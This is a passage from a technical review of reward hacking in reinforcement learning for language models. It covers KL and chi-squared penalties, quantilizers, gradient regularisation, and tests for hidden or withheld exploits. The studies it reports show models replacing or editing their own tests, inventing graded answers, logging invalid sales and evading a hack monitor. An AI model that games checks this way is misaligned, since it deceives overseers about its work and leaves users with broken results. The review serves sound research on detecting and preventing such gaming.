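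Suppose a policy raises its average proxy reward by about 10 using rare, extreme outputs. It could produce outputs that score above 100 in 10% of cases, outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases, and so on. The divergence this takes depends on how rare those outputs were under the reference policy:

| Proxy reward above | Share of outputs after training | KL if the starting chance was 1/x³ | KL if the starting chance was e^(−x) |
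|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case (third column), the policy can get the same gain with less and less divergence by using rarer and more extreme outputs. In the light-tailed case, the divergence stays near 10 nats.

The policy in the bottom row behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so its true reward is almost unchanged even though its proxy reward is very high. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart" because the optimisation achieves nothing useful. In practice, the rare outputs could also do harm.

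The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, proxy reward and divergence would more likely both grow large. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the divergence fixed, because the policy can then raise its proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere.

More encouragingly, they also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if true reward has no upper bound and both true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. For example, if a proxy scores outstanding and terrible answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores will belong mostly to mediocre answers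 that the proxy happened to overrate.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on language models of 1.4B and 7B parameters. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would diverge from the original policy by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the exploit was very inefficient. A stronger search might find more efficient exploits.

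If reward models are usually light-tailed, heavy tails do not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors depend on the true reward, because answers with large positive errors tend to have features people dislike.

Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward. A score for the share of tests passed is already capped at 1, so a coding agent can't get a high average score from rare hacks alone. But a cap can distort a task whose true reward is heavy-tailed. If a trading agent's penalty for losses is capped, for example, it has no more reason to avoid a huge loss than one that just reaches the cap.

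### Quantilizers

Another way to deal with extreme errors is to limit how much more likely any behaviour can become. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a 2016 workshop paper on "quantilizers". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

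A quantilizer starts from a distribution of behaviour that the designers trust, such as trades made by competent humans. It ranks these behaviours by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from them in their original proportions. If q is 0.1, each behaviour in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely, and the rest are never chosen.

No behaviour can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. It follows that for any cost that is never negative,

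expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

For q = 0.1, if the human trades cause $200 of unmeasured damage on average, the quantilizer's trades cause at most $2,000 on average. If one human trade in 100,000 would trigger a crash, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's trades would.

The bound holds however large the proxy's errors are, because the proxy affects only the ranking. An output with a proxy reward of a million and a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁸ could rise to a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁷, while a maximiser would choose it every time.

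The same cap limits useful behaviour. If the trusted distribution solves a hard problem in one attempt in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will solve it in at most one attempt in 100. Reducing q raises the cap on both success and damage. The method also depends on the exploit being rare in the trusted distribution. If 1% of a language model's programs are lookup tables and these have the highest proxy rewards, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will produce them 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 will produce them every time.

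Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since choosing among n answers can make any answer at most n times as likely. A developer can therefore limit the expected harm by limiting the number of samples. However, these factors multiply if the system makes a series of decisions. An agent that quantilizes each of ten actions separately, with q = 0.1, could make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. The designers would have to quantilize whole plans to keep the factor at ten.

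### Penalising outliers with chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the penalty but replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1),

where the average is over the trained policy's behaviour. If the policy makes an output 1,000 times as likely, that output contributes log 1,000, or 6.9, to the average behind the KL divergence, but 999 to the average behind χ². In the last row of the heavy-tailed example, KL is 0.0003 nats and χ² is about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out that policy.

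This protection requires the reward to have finite variance under the reference policy. If the probability of a proxy reward above x fell only as 1/x^1.5, a policy could achieve a high average proxy reward even with a small χ² divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues also measure the distance between policies differently. A standard KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation, whereas their measure compares how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step is close to the reference policy by the standard measure, but it can eventually push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps.

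The new penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each gain over that policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 4, the subtracted term is 1.2. A proxy gain of 1.6 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, while a proxy gain of 1.0 does not guarantee any improvement. The 2022 sweep showed that a good correlation on the current policy's behaviour does not prevent gaming by itself, but it can if χ² is also small enough. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can provide such a guarantee in general.

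In their experiments, they tried a range of strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the best true reward. A fair measure of cost is how much of the gap each method closed between the reference policy and a policy trained directly on the true reward:

| Task | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 84% |
| COVID | 1% | 11% |
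| Glucose | −3% | 86% |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the COVID and glucose tasks, however, the KL penalty on actions left the policy about as good as it was before training. Even with the chi-squared penalty, the policy missed most of the possible improvement in the COVID task. A developer who can't measure true reward would probably choose a worse penalty strength than the researchers did and get less from either method.

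For language models, the difference between the two penalties was small. True reward rose from 16.37 for the reference policy to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, with some variation between runs. Without a penalty, it fell to 9.16.

Chi-squared divergence between situations is also harder to compute than a KL penalty on actions, which needs only the probabilities that the two policies already provide. For the chi-squared divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues had to train an additional network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and update it alternately with the policy.

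### Penalising steep gradients

All of these penalties discourage a policy from moving far, even when the move is an improvement. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead try to steer training towards regions where the proxy is accurate. They argue that exploits often depend on precise details, so a slight change in the policy loses the reward. In one of their runs, for example, a model got high scores from a judge by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags.

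On a graph of proxy reward against the policy's weights, an exploit like this would be a sharp peak. Gradient regularisation favours flatter regions by subtracting a penalty for steepness. If J is the expected proxy reward and ∇J is its slope with respect to the weights, training maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. At each update, the algorithm calculates the slope, makes a small trial change to the weights and calculates the slope again. The difference shows which way the slope is getting steeper, and the update steers away from it.

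Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on the GSM8K maths problems. Some runs checked the final answer by a fixed rule, with extra reward for correct formatting. In others, a 1.5B judge model graded the solution, and the policy could learn to fool it even though the judge was given the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on the test problems:

| Source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
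|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The value of the KL penalty depended on the quality of the reward. With the easily fooled judge, it prevented the 1.5B policy from collapsing. With the fixed rule, which was much harder to game, it gave no benefit at either size and lowered the 0.5B policy's score by about eight points. Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in every comparison, but it did not fully make up for a poor reward, since a policy trained with it and the judge still scored 8 to 15 points below one trained with it and the fixed rule.

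The methods also produced different results on general instruction following, where a language model compared the policy's answers with reference answers. At 3B parameters, the policy's win rate was 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of these runs early, based on the win rate during training, so in this experiment adding a KL penalty raised the win rate above what early stopping achieved alone. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' result and supports their warning that the result might depend on the training settings.

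A related method, "reference resets", periodically makes the current policy the new reference policy. The KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each stage of training, but not how far it moves in total. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1B model to summarise Reddit posts, its win rate was 62.2% with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. No fixed penalty they tried matched the resets, although in theory the best policy after several resets is the same as the best policy under a single, weaker penalty. The route training takes therefore seems to matter as well as the distance. However, resets require many more training steps.

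Gradient regularisation adds little computation. In one experiment, it increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total rose by about 1%. Developers also have to tune its strength, as Ackermann and colleagues did for each method they compared.

A more serious limitation is that some exploits may not be sharp. The theory links flatness to an accurate proxy under assumptions that do not strictly fit language models, and it does not rule out flat regions where the proxy is inaccurate. Ackermann and colleagues saw no such regions and know of no proxies that have them. But a lookup table in a coding task might be an example, since it passes the visible tests however the policy words the rest of the program. Gradient regularisation could then favour the exploit over code that genuinely attempts the task but fails after small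 changes.

### Reasoning training and reasoning budgets

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. Comparing the same model before and after this training shows what extra optimisation does when network size stays fixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of models, using eight test environments released in May 2026.

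Five of the environments do not involve coding. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In one of the three coding environments, the model works at a command line and must complete several tasks, but one of the task files is empty. The model has access to the grading script, which checks only that each answer exists and has the right format, so it can get full marks by inventing an answer.

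All four models gamed the tests more often after reinforcement learning, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. OLMo-3-32B had the smallest increase, and its earlier version had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other models. On average, gaming rose by 301% in the coding environments and by 43% in the others, perhaps because the models' reinforcement learning included many coding problems.

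Part of the increase reflects greater skill. Before reinforcement learning, the models sometimes did not get far enough in the more complicated environments to have a chance to cheat. The developers keep most of their training data secret, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned to cheat from flawed training tasks or whether reasoning training encourages gaming more generally. If flawed tasks are the cause, fixing them might reduce gaming with less loss of ability than shortening the training would.

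Developers and users can also limit how much a finished model reasons. The researchers compared low and high reasoning settings, which for some models were budgets of about 2,500 and 16,000 tokens. All six models gamed the tests more often on the high setting, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one environment where more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales task, for example, the Claude models cheated less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more.

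Turning reasoning off was not a safe choice either. The two Claude models had their highest rates of gaming, or tied for the highest, with no reasoning. A little reasoning may let a model reconsider a tempting shortcut, while a lot may give it time to find a better one. A smaller budget also tends to make a model worse at difficult tasks, and the study did not measure how much useful work would be lost at the lower settings. All the frontier models in this comparison date from 2025, so the best setting for a current model could differ.

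Developers could instead reduce optimisation pressure by training on easier problems. *We need to RL less*, a forum post from 2026, hypothesises that models learn to game rewards because developers train them mostly on problems they nearly always fail. It proposes using problems that a model solves about once in four attempts instead of once in 64. The post supports this with recent incidents and analogies, but no experiment.

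Arithmetic makes the idea somewhat plausible. Suppose a model tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts, however hard the problem is. If it solves a problem honestly in 1.5% of attempts, 40% of its rewarded attempts are exploits. If it solves an easier problem honestly in 25% of attempts, only about 4% are exploits, so training reinforces honest work far more often than the exploit.

Avoiding problems near the limit of a model's ability could slow its learning a lot, because those problems seem to teach it the most. One commenter on the post imagined that each easier problem might teach a tenth as much and cause a hundredth as much misalignment. A developer could then use ten times as many problems to reach the same ability with a tenth of the misalignment. The commenter made up these numbers and knew of no study that had measured the real ones.

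## Testing whether gaming is gone or hidden

When a policy trained under a limit shows no gaming, testers still have to check for unmeasured gaming, a withheld exploit and an unexercised flaw, which takes several steps:

| Step | What testers do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure true reward on held-out tests | Unmeasured gaming |
| 2 | Ask the model to identify the exploit, then to use it | A withheld exploit |
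| 3 | Lift the limit, resume training on the same proxy reward, and compare how soon gaming appears with a fresh run | An unexercised flaw, and anything the policy had already learned about exploiting it |
| 4 | Repeat the tests at the size that developers plan to deploy | A flaw that only larger policies exploit |

The first two steps take little compute because they need only samples from the finished policy. Lifting the limit requires new training runs, and testing at full size can take as much compute as training the final model.

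### Measuring true reward

Held-out tests must also catch exploits that developers don't already know about. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to solve puzzles by writing an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model returned both its solution and the function that tested it, so it could replace the test with one that always passes, delete the rule that each number may appear only once, or swap in an easier puzzle.

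An automatic monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalised the outputs it flagged, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have reported a hack rate of zero, but a separate test function that the model could not edit exposed the gaming.

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and count honest failures as gaming. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker supplies the true reward. In one training run, many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that a flawed checker missed. As with SpecBench, someone has to read a sample of the programs to tell whether the gap comes from gaming or honest bugs.

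The exploit must also remain available during the test. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small language models edit the code that tested their programs. They measured hack rates with this access; without it, the rates would have been zero whatever the models had learned. They measured coding ability without access, so hacks could not count as solved problems.

Their experiment also shows why one measurement during training isn't enough. Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but their own programs failed the checks in the rewritten tests. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly attempted the problems honestly. They then learned to replace the checks with print statements that always pass, and hacking dominated the rest of training. The same thing happened with all five random seeds for each model. A tester who looked only at step 20 might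 have concluded that the hacking had ended.

Hacking returned because honest solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, the more capable model, Phi-4-mini, never went back to hacking, although Llama-3.2-3B did. When Wu and Tang capped the number of correct solutions that training could learn from, hacking returned sooner. Limiting capacity could cause the same problem, because a limit that makes a policy worse at the task also reduces the reward it gets from honest solutions.

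Training for longer under the same limit can show whether the limit has only delayed an exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested whether easier training problems, which had reduced hacking, had only slowed it down. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the hack rate. The policies restricted to five or ten trusted directions would have failed this check, because they began gaming at about step 200.

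### How much a clean sample can rule out

Even a perfect test can miss a rare exploit, just as a sweep with few seeds can. If a policy games the reward in a share p of independent runs, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that n clean runs fail to rule out with 95% confidence. For 300 runs,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A handy approximation for large samples is 3/n:

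| Clean independent runs | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% exploit rate may be tolerable for a prototype, but it would mean 10,000 exploits a month for a coding agent that handles a million tasks a month.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and often they aren't. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembered earlier games, and could find the hidden answer instead of guessing it. Once an agent had cheated, it almost always cheated again. If such an agent completes 20 clean sequences, it is safer to count them as 20 runs than as 200 games, because the games within a sequence depend on one another. Cheating could then still occur in up to 14% of sequences, whereas counting 200 independent games would put the limit at about 1.5% of games. Similarly, 300 programs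 written for 30 problems are closer to 30 independent runs than to 300 if the exploit tends to appear on some problems and not others.

The limit also rises if the test misses exploits. If the test catches only half of them, the limit after 300 clean runs is about 2%. If a policy games the reward only when it finds an editable test file, and one task in 1,000 contains such a file, 300 randomly chosen tasks have only a 26% chance of including even one. Testers should therefore build tasks around the situations that worry them instead of relying on random tasks to include them.

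Testers need even larger samples to show that a capacity limit reduced a rare exploit. If the limit cut the hack rate from 2% to 1%, they would need roughly 2,300 runs of each policy for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

### Asking the model about the exploit

A policy may know an exploit without using it in any of the sampled runs. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang tested for this by questioning their 14B coding model at many points during training. They showed it the same collection of tasks and programs each time and asked three questions about each program:

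- Does it solve the task?
- Would a limited set of tests accept it?
- Is there a specific way it could pass such tests without solving the task?

The model saw no test results. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and their scores agreed well with human ratings. The probe score is the share of hacks in the collection for which all three answers scored at least 4. A score of 0.73 means the model could recognise and explain 73% of the hacks it was shown.

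The probe score rose before the hack rate did, passing 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before the hack rate first stayed above 25%. The researchers also compared saved versions of the model that were hacking in fewer than 5% of outputs. After another 20 steps of training, those with low probe scores had a hack rate of about 5%, while those with high scores had a rate of 37%. Two policies with similarly low hack rates in a behavioural test can therefore differ greatly in how often they game after further training.

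Reading the model's written reasoning would have revealed less than questioning the model did, because about a third of the knowledge of exploit mechanisms found by questioning was missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

A high score is a reason to run harder tests, especially if the score has risen during training on the proxy, but it does not prove that the model intends to cheat. A good code reviewer could answer all three questions, and the third question suggests what to look for. The probe also shows the model a finished exploit, so it measures recognition more than invention.

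A low probe score is more reassuring when the hack rate is also low. The 1.5B model, which rarely gamed the reward, ended training with a score of only 0.10, against 0.78 for the 14B model. Since Beigi and colleagues put the score for honest behaviour at about 0.15, the small model seems not to have learned the exploits, rather than to be hiding them. It may also have been too weak to explain code that it partly understood. Testing it with the exploit in plain view, as with the model that copied hinted answers, would help settle this.

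Asking a model to use an exploit is a more demanding test than asking it about one. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits about 25% of the time, but Qwen 3 32B did so less than 5% of the time. The models differed mainly in their inclination to exploit, but a developer who watched only for spontaneous gaming would have thought they differed greatly in ability.

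EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning after first trying to produce gaming through reinforcement learning alone, mostly with 8B and 14B Qwen 3 models. The team varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts, and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. Unless the prompt explicitly asked for exploits, the models learned to game the checkers very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between flawed and secure rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. If those runs had included a capacity limit, testers could easily have credited it with a low hack rate it didn't cause. Testers therefore need to see gaming in a run without the limit before they can conclude much from a run with the limit that shows none.

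A model that deliberately conceals an exploit might also lie when asked about it, so its internal activity is another useful source of evidence. Beigi and colleagues found directions in the 14B model's activations that corresponded to the three kinds of knowledge they had asked about. Removing those directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy outside the test environment fell only from 61% to 59%. However, it also increased the number of ordinary failures in the test environment. The method requires access to the weights and depends on labels derived from the model's answers, so it may not work on a model that had lied from the beginning.

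### Switching the reward and switching it back

Good behaviour can return without the knowledge of an exploit going away. Beigi and colleagues showed this by copying the 14B model at about step 180, when 40% of its outputs were hacks, and training the copies on different rewards:

| Reward after step 180 | Later hack rate | Later probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The same flawed tests | About 0.65 | 0.78 |
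| The true reward | 0.03 | About 0.73 |
| Random numbers | 0.04 to 0.07 | About 0.15 |

Under the true reward, the hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, but the probe score barely moved. When the researchers restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained gaming returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

This experiment changed the reward but not the policy's capacity. It shows that a clean policy can be close to gaming again, but it is not evidence about what happens when developers lift a limit on size, rank or sparsity.

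The leftover hacks may explain much of the fast return, since training can reinforce only behavior the model still shows. With eight attempts per problem and a hack rate of 3%, the model would hack at least once on about 22% of problems.

General practice might also have helped. By the time the flawed tests returned, the model had trained for about 260 steps and was better at programming tasks than when it started. Training a copy on the true reward for its first 260 steps, then switching it to the flawed tests, would show how much of the head start came from having learned the exploits.

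The random reward produced a similarly low hack rate but a much lower probe score. This could mean that the model lost its knowledge of the exploits, or that meaningless training damaged its ability to answer questions. Moving the model back to the flawed tests would have helped distinguish these explanations. If gaming had taken about 164 steps to return, the low score would have looked like real forgetting.

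In three other copies, the researchers fixed two of the three known weaknesses in the tests and left the third open. Within 60 steps, the model was using the remaining exploit in 49% to 61% of its outputs, depending on the exploit. Its ability to explain the exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. Testers who block a known exploit should therefore check for other exploits as well as the one they blocked.

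### Lifting a limit on capacity

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a policy under a cap on size, rank or sparsity, lifts the cap, and measures how long gaming takes to return. The closest evidence comes from experiments with KL penalties, in which Ackermann and colleagues repeatedly reset the reference policy so that the trained policy could move further than the original penalty allowed. They scored the results with a separate reward model, which they treated as the true reward. Compared with a fixed reference, resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points in three of four model set-ups and lowered it by half a point in the fourth. Loosening a limit in stages therefore does not necessarily bring gaming back. But the penalty was never removed, and the policy had time to settle after each reset.

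Ward and colleagues also came close, by adding two small sets of neurons to a model and directing what it learned from flagged hacks into only the second. With both sets active, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. With the second set removed, gaming of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Removing part of a network can therefore remove gaming from its behaviour when training has concentrated the gaming there. An ordinary cap on size or rank doesn't cause that concentration. Switching neurons on and off also doesn't measure how quickly the remaining network would relearn the exploit.

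Depending on the type of cap, testers can lift it by reducing a KL penalty, raising an adapter's rank, or letting training change weights that had been fixed at zero. To enlarge a small network, they can add units whose outgoing weights start at zero, so the policy behaves exactly as before until training resumes. They should then continue training on the same proxy reward and measure true reward regularly.

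The resumed run needs two comparisons. One is a fresh run without the limit. The other is a policy that had the same limit and the same amount of training, but on the true reward or on tests without the exploit. Testers lift the limit on this second policy too and move it to the flawed reward, which controls for general practice at the task. The results can then point to different explanations:

| When gaming appears after the limit is gone | Likely explanation |
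|---|---|
| Much sooner than in both comparisons | The limited policy had already learned something about the exploit |
| At about the same time as in both comparisons | The limit had prevented the exploit, but the reward is still flawed |
| Later than in the fresh run, or never | Earlier training gave some lasting protection, or the policy has become hard to train |
| Not in any of the runs | The exploit may need a larger policy, longer training or better exploration |

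Research on unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from models, already uses tests of this kind. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit appeared to erase a secret, but an internal probe could still read it perfectly, and a single step of training on the secret brought it back. The edit had suppressed the secret without removing it.

*UNO* (2025) measured how readily image generators relearned a kind of image they had been made to forget, and compared them with a model retrained from scratch without those images. Every unlearned model relearned handwritten digits less readily than the retrained model, but every one relearned celebrity faces more readily. A test result on one task may therefore not hold on another.

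Slow relearning can result from general damage to the policy, which testers need to rule out. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little of the forgotten material because their general behaviour had collapsed. A badly pruned policy could pass the lift-the-limit test for the same reason, so testers should check that it can still learn an unrelated task at a normal speed.

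The timing of a limit may also matter. *DETER* (2026) measures how much medical text it takes to restore a language model's knowledge of a suppressed subject. Suppressing the subject during pretraining made the knowledge much harder to restore than removing it afterwards did. By analogy, later training can probably undo more of a limit added after pretraining than of one present from the start, although nobody seems to have tested this for exploits.

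The resumed run should last at least as long as any training the policy is likely to receive later. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found that corrected rewards generally worked for new policies with different random seeds. But in the glucose simulator, performance got worse when training ran for much longer than it had during the correction, which a brief test would have missed.

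### Repeating the tests at deployment size

Developers often try a safety measure on small models because large ones are expensive. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a reason for caution about this practice. Consistency training fine-tunes a model to give similar answers across samples or across versions of a prompt. In one variant, the model writes several answers and trains on the one it is most confident in.

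The researchers first trained models to game rewards, for example by hardcoding test answers, and then applied five such methods. Among models of 7B to 20B parameters, gaming fell in 58% of runs, and the average change across all runs was a drop of about 9 percentage points. At 70B, gaming fell in none of the ten runs and rose by an average of 23 points. By contrast, the methods reduced emergent misalignment, another kind of bad behaviour, more often at 70B (all ten runs) than in the smaller models (61% of runs).

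The reversal is less certain than the ten-out-of-ten result makes it look. The runs used only two 70B models with one random seed each, so they share much of their starting behaviour. Size was also not the only difference, because the larger models trained with a lower learning rate and more passes through the data. Africa and Mani call the result exploratory and suggest that larger models may game rewards more coherently, which training for consistency would reinforce.

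Consistency training does not limit capacity, but the same problem could affect a rank cap or a KL penalty. A rank-16 adapter that prevents gaming in an 8B model might not prevent it in a 70B model that can already carry out the exploit. If repeating every test on the full-size model would cost too much, developers can at least measure its true reward and question it, since neither requires more training. When the limit is the model's size itself, the relevant size for these tests is that of the model likely to replace it.

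### Comparing a policy with a small trusted one

Pan and colleagues tested detectors for cases where true reward is unavailable or arrives too late to help. These detectors compare a new policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized policy that people have checked and found acceptable. At regular intervals while the new policy runs, the detector compares its probabilities of taking each action with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. It combines the differences into one score, and a high score marks the new policy as suspicious.

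One of the distances is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two policies' action probabilities and M is their average, it equals

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Suppose the trusted policy accelerates 90% of the time in some situation and brakes 10% of the time, while the new policy does the reverse. The divergence is then 0.37 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69. If the policies differ this much at 10 of 27 pauses and agree at the rest, the mean divergence is 0.14 and the range, which is the largest divergence minus the smallest, is 0.37. A new policy that differs from the trusted one by 0.14 at every pause has the same mean but a range of 0.

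Pan and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The Hellinger distance in the table is another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
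|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Highway merge, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| COVID rules, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector did badly on at least one task. For the COVID rules, one detector was slightly worse than guessing and another was right 88% of the time. A developer who can't measure true reward would have no reliable way to choose between them.

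The figures are also imprecise because they come from so few policies. The COVID task has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, which make 42 pairs. The worst detector ranked 19 pairs correctly and the best ranked 37. Each problematic policy appears in 7 pairs, so a different score for one of them could move the result by up to 17 percentage points. The researchers also left out policies that they found hard to classify, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

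The detectors measure how much two policies differ, not whether either one games the reward. A larger policy with a better honest strategy will also differ from the small one. A policy with a strong KL penalty will stay close to its reference whether or not it games the reward, so comparing it with that reference adds little. Alarms are best used to choose which policies a person should watch.

A detector meant for testing should stay out of training, just as the true reward does. If developers added its score to the reward to discourage suspicious behaviour, Pan and colleagues warn, the policy would be optimising against the detector, which would have to withstand that pressure. If it doesn't, the policy can switch to an exploit the detector misses, as the puzzle-solving model did.

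## Weighing the cost against repairing the reward

A cap on capacity can pass all of these tests and still be the wrong choice if another remedy would prevent as much gaming and leave the policy more useful. Developers can also repair the reward, penalize or discard outputs that game it, or pay someone to check the finished work.

Comparing remedies by hack rate alone favours whichever one makes the policy accomplish the least, since a policy that passes no tests can't have gamed any. Comparing them at equal proxy reward works within a capacity sweep, where every policy trains on the same proxy. It doesn't work when a remedy changes the proxy, because passing 80% of a thorough set of tests is harder than passing 80% of a lax one. A fairer method is to tune each remedy until the policies earn equal true reward on a shared held-out measure, then compare their hack rates and the remedies' other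 drawbacks. If a remedy can't reach that true reward at any setting, the shortfall is one of its drawbacks.

### When a lower hack rate costs too much

Suppose a coding agent attempts 1,000 tasks, with and without a cap:

| Outcome | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 600 | 440 |
| Hack | 200 | 50 |
| Visible failure | 200 | 510 |

The cap cuts the hack rate from 20% to 5%. Of the 200 tasks that the uncapped agent hacked, the capped agent solves 40 honestly, hacks 50 and visibly fails 110. But it also fails 200 tasks that the uncapped agent solved honestly, so the cap reduces honest successes by 160 overall.

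Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how much harm a hack does. If an honest success is worth 1, a visible failure 0 and a hack −c, the uncapped agent is worth 600 − 200c and the capped one 440 − 50c. The cap is better only if c is above about 1.07. It is probably much lower for a prototype that its author will soon rewrite, but could be 100 for software that controls an insulin pump.

Even a high c doesn't necessarily make the cap the best option. If better tests produced an agent with 590 honest successes and 60 hacks, that agent would be worth more than the capped one unless c exceeded 15. Alternatively, a reviewer could read all 800 programs that the uncapped agent presents as finished. If the reviewer caught every hack and each reading reduced the total value by 0.1, the result would be worth 600 − 80 = 520, more than the capped agent is worth at any c.

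Developers should also compare the cap with simply training for less time. The uncapped agent probably reached 440 honest successes at some earlier point in training. If the version saved at that point hacked only 30 tasks, stopping early would have beaten the cap at the same true reward. If it hacked 120, the cap reduced hacking more than stopping early would have. This check requires little beyond an evaluation, as long as the developers saved the earlier versions.

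### A larger model or a better reward

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a July 2026 study, varied both model size and reward design, so the two remedies can be compared directly. The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2B to 32B parameters. Each received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones.

The first reward, called "outcome-only", depended on whether the question was dangerous and whether the reply contained a refusal phrase, but not on what an answer said. The researchers deliberately weighted dangerous questions more heavily. Refusing a dangerous question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. Dangerous questions made up 234 of the 649 training questions, so a policy that could not tell the two kinds apart would average about +0.12 by refusing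 everything and −0.12 by answering everything, ignoring small adjustments for length and repetition. A larger model that recognises harmless questions has less reason to refuse them, which may partly explain the effect of size.

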